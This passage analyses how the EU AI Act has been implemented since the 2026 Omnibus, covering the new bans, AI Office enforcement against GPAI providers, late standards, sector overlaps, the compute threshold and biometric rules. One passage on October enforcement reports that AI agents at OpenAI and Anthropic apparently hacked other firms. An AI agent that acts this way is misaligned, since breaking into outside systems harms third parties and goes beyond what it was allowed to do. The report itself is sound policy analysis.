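The Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the regulation's footnotes. Marcelin and Killmayer's timeline page wrongly gives 29 May for both.

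### The new bans and the deadlines of 2026

Besides postponing rules, the Omnibus added two bans to the Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either ban, but the Council and the Parliament both called for action on such tools in March 2026. Article 5 lists the bans as separate points, for a total of ten prohibited practices, but the Commission counts nine on its AI Act page because it treats the two additions as one.

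A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system meant to produce such material. It can also break them with a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation's recitals mention filtering, refusal training and limits on use as possible measures. A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system in order to produce the material, so generating such an image by accident is not a breach. These are prohibited practices, so the highest tier of fines applies.

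The transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes started to apply on 2 August 2026. From the same date, providers of new generative systems had to mark their output in a way that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, a compromise between the Commission's proposal of 2 February 2027 and the Parliament's of 2 November 2026. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives this extra time as three months, but it is four.

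### Enforcement against GPAI providers since August 2026

The Commission's powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported the next day in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office first used them to ask for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

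The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training content. Mills (2026) says in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests were sent on 1 September, probably mistaking the date of the announcement for the date they were sent.

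The Office has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published shortly before the powers took effect, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, about one for every provider that received a request. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

In October the Office turned to specific incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies involved. Citing Euronews, Constantin wrote in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that the Office was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked other firms.

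Constantin adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Madiega writes that in principle the Act does not apply to systems and models before they are on the market or in service. If an agent ran on an unreleased model during a company's internal tests, the company could argue that the Act did not yet cover it.

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens the formal proceedings that lead to a fine, so an investigation does not mean that a fine will follow. There were no reports of a fine against a GPAI provider by early December 2026.

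## The implementation questions the briefings raised, and what became of them

Both 2024 editions have a passage near the end on the policy debate, which mostly reports other people's views. In Madiega's wording, Philipp Hacker "stresses", Cornelia Kutterer "argues" and some academics "warn". He gives each objection a clause or two, without the reasoning behind it, and does not say which ones convince him. The main exception is standards, where he writes in his own voice that timely standardisation "will be key" to implementing the Act.

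Madiega introduces the objections as questions about the Act's final text, but two of the works he cites slightly predate it. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, worked from a leaked compromise proposal of 7 December 2023 and called her article a "beta version", to be adapted once the text was available. *The Amsterdam Paper* (Helberger, Naudts and colleagues, 2024) offered recommendations for the "technical finalisation" of the rules on GPAI models, so it too addressed a text that officials could still change.

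### Late standards

An endnote in both editions gives January 2025 as the deadline for the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for the Act. According to Marcelin and Killmayer's timeline, which EPRS updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and the standards bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Madiega's date may come from an earlier draft of the request.

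The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, a year and a half after the April 2025 deadline. It covers quality management at AI system providers, and the other standards were still in development that month. The Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models. It instead points providers to the code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, count about 35 separate standardisation activities. Companies told them that some standards would take at least twelve months to implement. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, so a company that needs a year would need the standards by the beginning of December 2026. Only one was out in October, so many companies will probably have less time than they say they need.

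The Commission's original plan set 2 December 2027 as the latest date for the rules on Annex III systems to start applying, so it would not have given companies more time. Lawmakers made that date fixed. Niestadt reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. That would have protected companies from further delays to the standards, but it could have postponed the rules indefinitely.

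In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy writer Laura Caroli points out that standards are voluntary and that the Act can apply without them, because companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the delay in standards a smaller problem than the member states' delays in setting up their enforcement structures, which the Act legally requires. Her legal point is right, but Hacker and colleagues expect companies without standards to depend on expensive expert opinions, which a large manufacturer can afford more easily than a start-up.

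In the third edition, Madiega also reports academics' warnings that the standard-setting process might not include representative groups of stakeholders and "risks privileging regulated parties". The fourth edition drops the words about regulated parties and adds that the process might not deal adequately with fundamental rights impact assessments. In 2021, Martin Ebers and colleagues had already objected that the draft Act gave private standards bodies too much power, without democratic oversight or a way to challenge a finished standard in court.

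Four years later, Hacker and colleagues wrote that large enterprises had most of the influence in the committees, to the disadvantage of small firms, civil society and academia. A standard on bias testing, for example, could settle how large a difference between groups of job applicants is acceptable, and people whom that choice could harm have little say in it. Hacker and colleagues proposed free access to the standards and more subsidies for small firms that take part.

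### Overlapping rules and the cost to small firms

According to Madiega, Hacker thought lawmakers had not fully aligned the Act with existing laws for particular sectors, and that this would cause needless red tape. He also expected substantial costs, especially for small firms developing narrow AI models.

Hacker's 2025 paper with Kilian and Costas, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society groups, gives examples of what he meant. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with a German rule on risk management in banks. Medical device makers said they were unsure about the order of the steps, because EU device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE marking (the sign that it meets EU rules), while the AI Act suggests that the marking comes first.

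The paper also objects that the Act requires medical systems to be appropriately "accurate". Accuracy can mislead in medicine. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses everyone who is ill. Under device law, the test is instead whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks.

Small firms have a further problem when they build on someone else's model. A provider of a high-risk system must document how the system works. When a company takes over another provider's system, the Act obliges the original provider to cooperate with it, but GPAI providers have no equivalent duty to companies that build on their models. Open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from the GPAI documentation duties. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on such a model may therefore lack information it needs to comply and have no legal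 means of getting it.

The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but the sample is too small to show how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the paper. Some civil society groups that took part disagreed with the companies, and one representative said nobody yet knew how the Act would work in practice.

Niestadt's briefing gives some support to the complaint about costs. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated a company's compliance costs at no more than €10,000. In 2025 it acknowledged that several of its estimates might have been too low.

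#### What the Omnibus changed

Hacker and colleagues wanted to stop applying the Act directly to most regulated products. Lawmakers would instead update each sector's law by August 2028, and the Act would apply again to any sector whose law they had not updated. The Omnibus is more cautious and lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector law already contains similar ones for AI, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). CADE lists medical devices, toys, lifts, watercraft and machinery among the areas concerned.

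If device law came to include its own rules on human oversight of diagnostic software, the Commission could limit the AI Act's oversight rules for that software, but requirements with no equivalent in device law would still apply. The relief therefore depends on later decisions by the Commission. CADE's list covers only products, so the mechanism does not seem to help a bank such as N26.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Omnibus mainly "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She accepts that it reduces duplication in principle, because one outside body can now check a product under both the AI Act and the sector's law. But few such bodies are qualified to do both. She also doubts that standards written for all sectors at once will suit fields as different as healthcare and policing.

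The Commission's estimates suggest that it expected the largest savings to come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, rather than from reducing overlap. That change accounted for €222.75 million, more than half of the estimated total of up to €429.5 million a year. The final law keeps a weaker version of the duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) has the opposite complaint. *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, which it published in June 2026, argues that the Omnibus weakens protection in several ways besides the delay:

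- More organisations may process sensitive personal data, such as data on disability, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.
- Equality bodies that want a company's documents under the Act must now request them through the market surveillance authority.
- Companies only have to support their staff's understanding of AI.
- Companies that use the filter provision have to register less information.

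EDF and Hacker disagree about using sensitive data to detect discrimination. An employer that wants to know whether its recruitment software unfairly rejects disabled applicants needs to know which applicants are disabled. Hacker and colleagues had therefore asked lawmakers to extend the permission to use such data to all AI systems, since low-risk systems can discriminate too. EDF objects that people lose the right to refuse, and that organisations will largely decide how much data they need. Under the law, organisations may use sensitive data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not suffice, and they may not reuse it or share it with third parties. Much depends on whether authorities check that organisations respect these limits.

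Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That fairly describes what the Omnibus did about standards, but not the changes EDF lists, which affect what organisations may do with people's data and how quickly an equality body can investigate them.

### The compute threshold

Hacker thought the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations was too high and would leave out models that ought to have the extra duties. Madiega does not give Hacker's reasons or preferred figure. A threshold of 10^24, for example, would have covered models trained with a tenth of the computation.

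Kutterer objected to the link between computation and risk. According to Madiega's summary, she called for a taxonomy that relates risk classes to what models can do and takes account of developments in open-source models. The December 2023 compromise tied systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission could assess with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Kutterer found that the agreement left both the benchmarks and the meaning of "systemic" unclear. Under a taxonomy like hers, a model good at finding security flaws in software might face duties related to cyberattacks even if it was trained with relatively little computation.

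Kutterer also warned that computation would become a less precise measure because hardware keeps improving. Her argument depends on the same mistake Madiega makes, treating FLOPs as a speed rather than a total number of operations. Faster chips make 10^25 operations quicker and cheaper to perform without changing what a model gains from them. Madiega's endnote defines FLOPs in almost the same words as Kutterer's, so he probably took the error from her paper.

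Better algorithms are a stronger reason to doubt the measure, because they let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. According to Kutterer, the December 2023 compromise already listed advances in algorithms as a reason for the Commission to amend the threshold.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold today with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. Neither later model would come under the presumption, though both would be as capable as the first. To cover them, the Commission would have to lower the threshold or designate such models individually.

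Such progress would support Kutterer's doubts about computation as a proxy, but it would not show that 10^25 was the wrong starting threshold. Madiega notes that US President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, a higher threshold.

The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when Raposo objected that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it.

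Computation now also helps determine who counts as the provider of a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes a new provider if it modifies a model using at least a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, further training with 10^25 would make the company a provider, but an adjustment with 10^22 would not. Hacker and colleagues support this rule but want lawmakers to write it into the Act, because courts can set guidelines aside.

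### Rights, impact assessments and biometric identification

Madiega reports that Helberger and colleagues wanted people to have more rights they could use against harm from AI. They also called for laws on workers' rights and the environmental impact of training models, and for clearer conditions for the research exemption. Their paper came out of a workshop organised by the AI, Media & Democracy Lab in Amsterdam and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

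The Act gives people a right to complain to an authority but does not cover compensation. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. People who suffer such damage must rely on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and on national law, which varies by country. Current law on compensation therefore gives Helberger and colleagues less of what they wanted than the Commission's plans would have when they wrote.

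Fundamental rights impact assessments were another compromise. According to a February 2024 Verfassungsblog article, early drafts left deployers almost unregulated, although how an organisation uses a system often determines whether the system does harm. The Parliament proposed the assessments to fill that gap, and the negotiators kept them but narrowed them substantially.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights for singling out banks and insurers among private companies, although many other businesses use AI in ways that could lead to discrimination. (The duty also covers private companies that provide public services.) Hacker and colleagues would apply it to all private deployers or to none, and they doubt that companies should have to assess every fundamental right, since these rights mainly bind the state. Civil society groups in the same study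 wanted stronger assessments. The duty is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so there is no experience yet of how it works.

Hacker wanted European supervision of biometric identification to stop some member states from getting around the rules. Lawmakers have not introduced it. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, but left systems used in law enforcement and border control to national authorities.

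The 2025 paper describes how police who may not identify people in a crowd in real time could get around the rules by recording the crowd and running the footage through a face database later. The surveillance would be much the same, and people might be just as reluctant to join a demonstration. Hacker and colleagues would therefore ban later identification too, with the same narrow exceptions.

However, they exaggerate when they write that the Act deals with later identification only through non-binding principles in a recital. Article 26(10) generally requires police who search footage for a particular suspect to ask a judge or an administrative authority for authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest. It also forbids untargeted searches. But these requirements are also among the high-risk rules that lawmakers have postponed to December 2027.

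### Further laws

Both editions predict that generative AI will lead the EU to amend other laws. The third names intellectual property, privacy and data protection, and cybersecurity. The fourth keeps only intellectual property and adds AI at work, competition and energy use. The third edition's list has held up well, since in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both data protection and cybersecurity law, although the Commission's stated aim was to simplify the rules.

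The four areas in the fourth edition stand as follows:

- **AI at work.** The Parliament had held hearings on a separate law by October 2025. Hacker and colleagues favour one because the treaty article behind much of the AI Act excludes rules on employees' rights. They would keep the Act's current rules until a new directive is in place.
- **Competition.** Madiega mentions uncertainty about how open generative AI will be. Companies in the 2025 interviews feared that the AI Act itself would strengthen large American providers, because customers assume that their products comply.
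- **Energy use.** GPAI providers must document the energy used to train their models, but most open-source providers are exempt. Hacker and colleagues want to limit that exemption to small firms.
- **Copyright.** The AI Office already supervises GPAI providers' copyright duties under the AI Act. The fourth edition mentions a possible revision of the Copyright Directive, which would be a separate step.

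A broader review may affect all of these areas. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*, the Commission is examining the combined effect of the EU's digital rules in a "digital fitness check", which it plans to adopt in the first quarter of 2027.

### The Parliament's power to object

In the fourth edition, Madiega adds that the Parliament can formally object to harmonised standards, delegated acts and implementing acts, but does not explain that an objection has a different effect on each.

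The Commission uses delegated acts to change or add to certain parts of the law, and the Parliament can block them, including, for example, one that raised the compute threshold to 10^26. Implementing acts, such as the July 2026 regulation on GPAI investigations, settle how to apply the law. The Parliament can only state that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then review the act but may keep it. The Parliament can also tell the Commission that a standard does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission decides whether to restrict or withdraw recognition of the standard.

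The first harmonised standard under the Act came out in October 2026, so the Parliament had none to object to before then. It is unclear whether the Parliament has formally objected to any of the Commission's acts. Its power to object to standards will matter more as the others appear, because a successful objection in late 2027 could leave companies without a recognised standard just before they have to comply.
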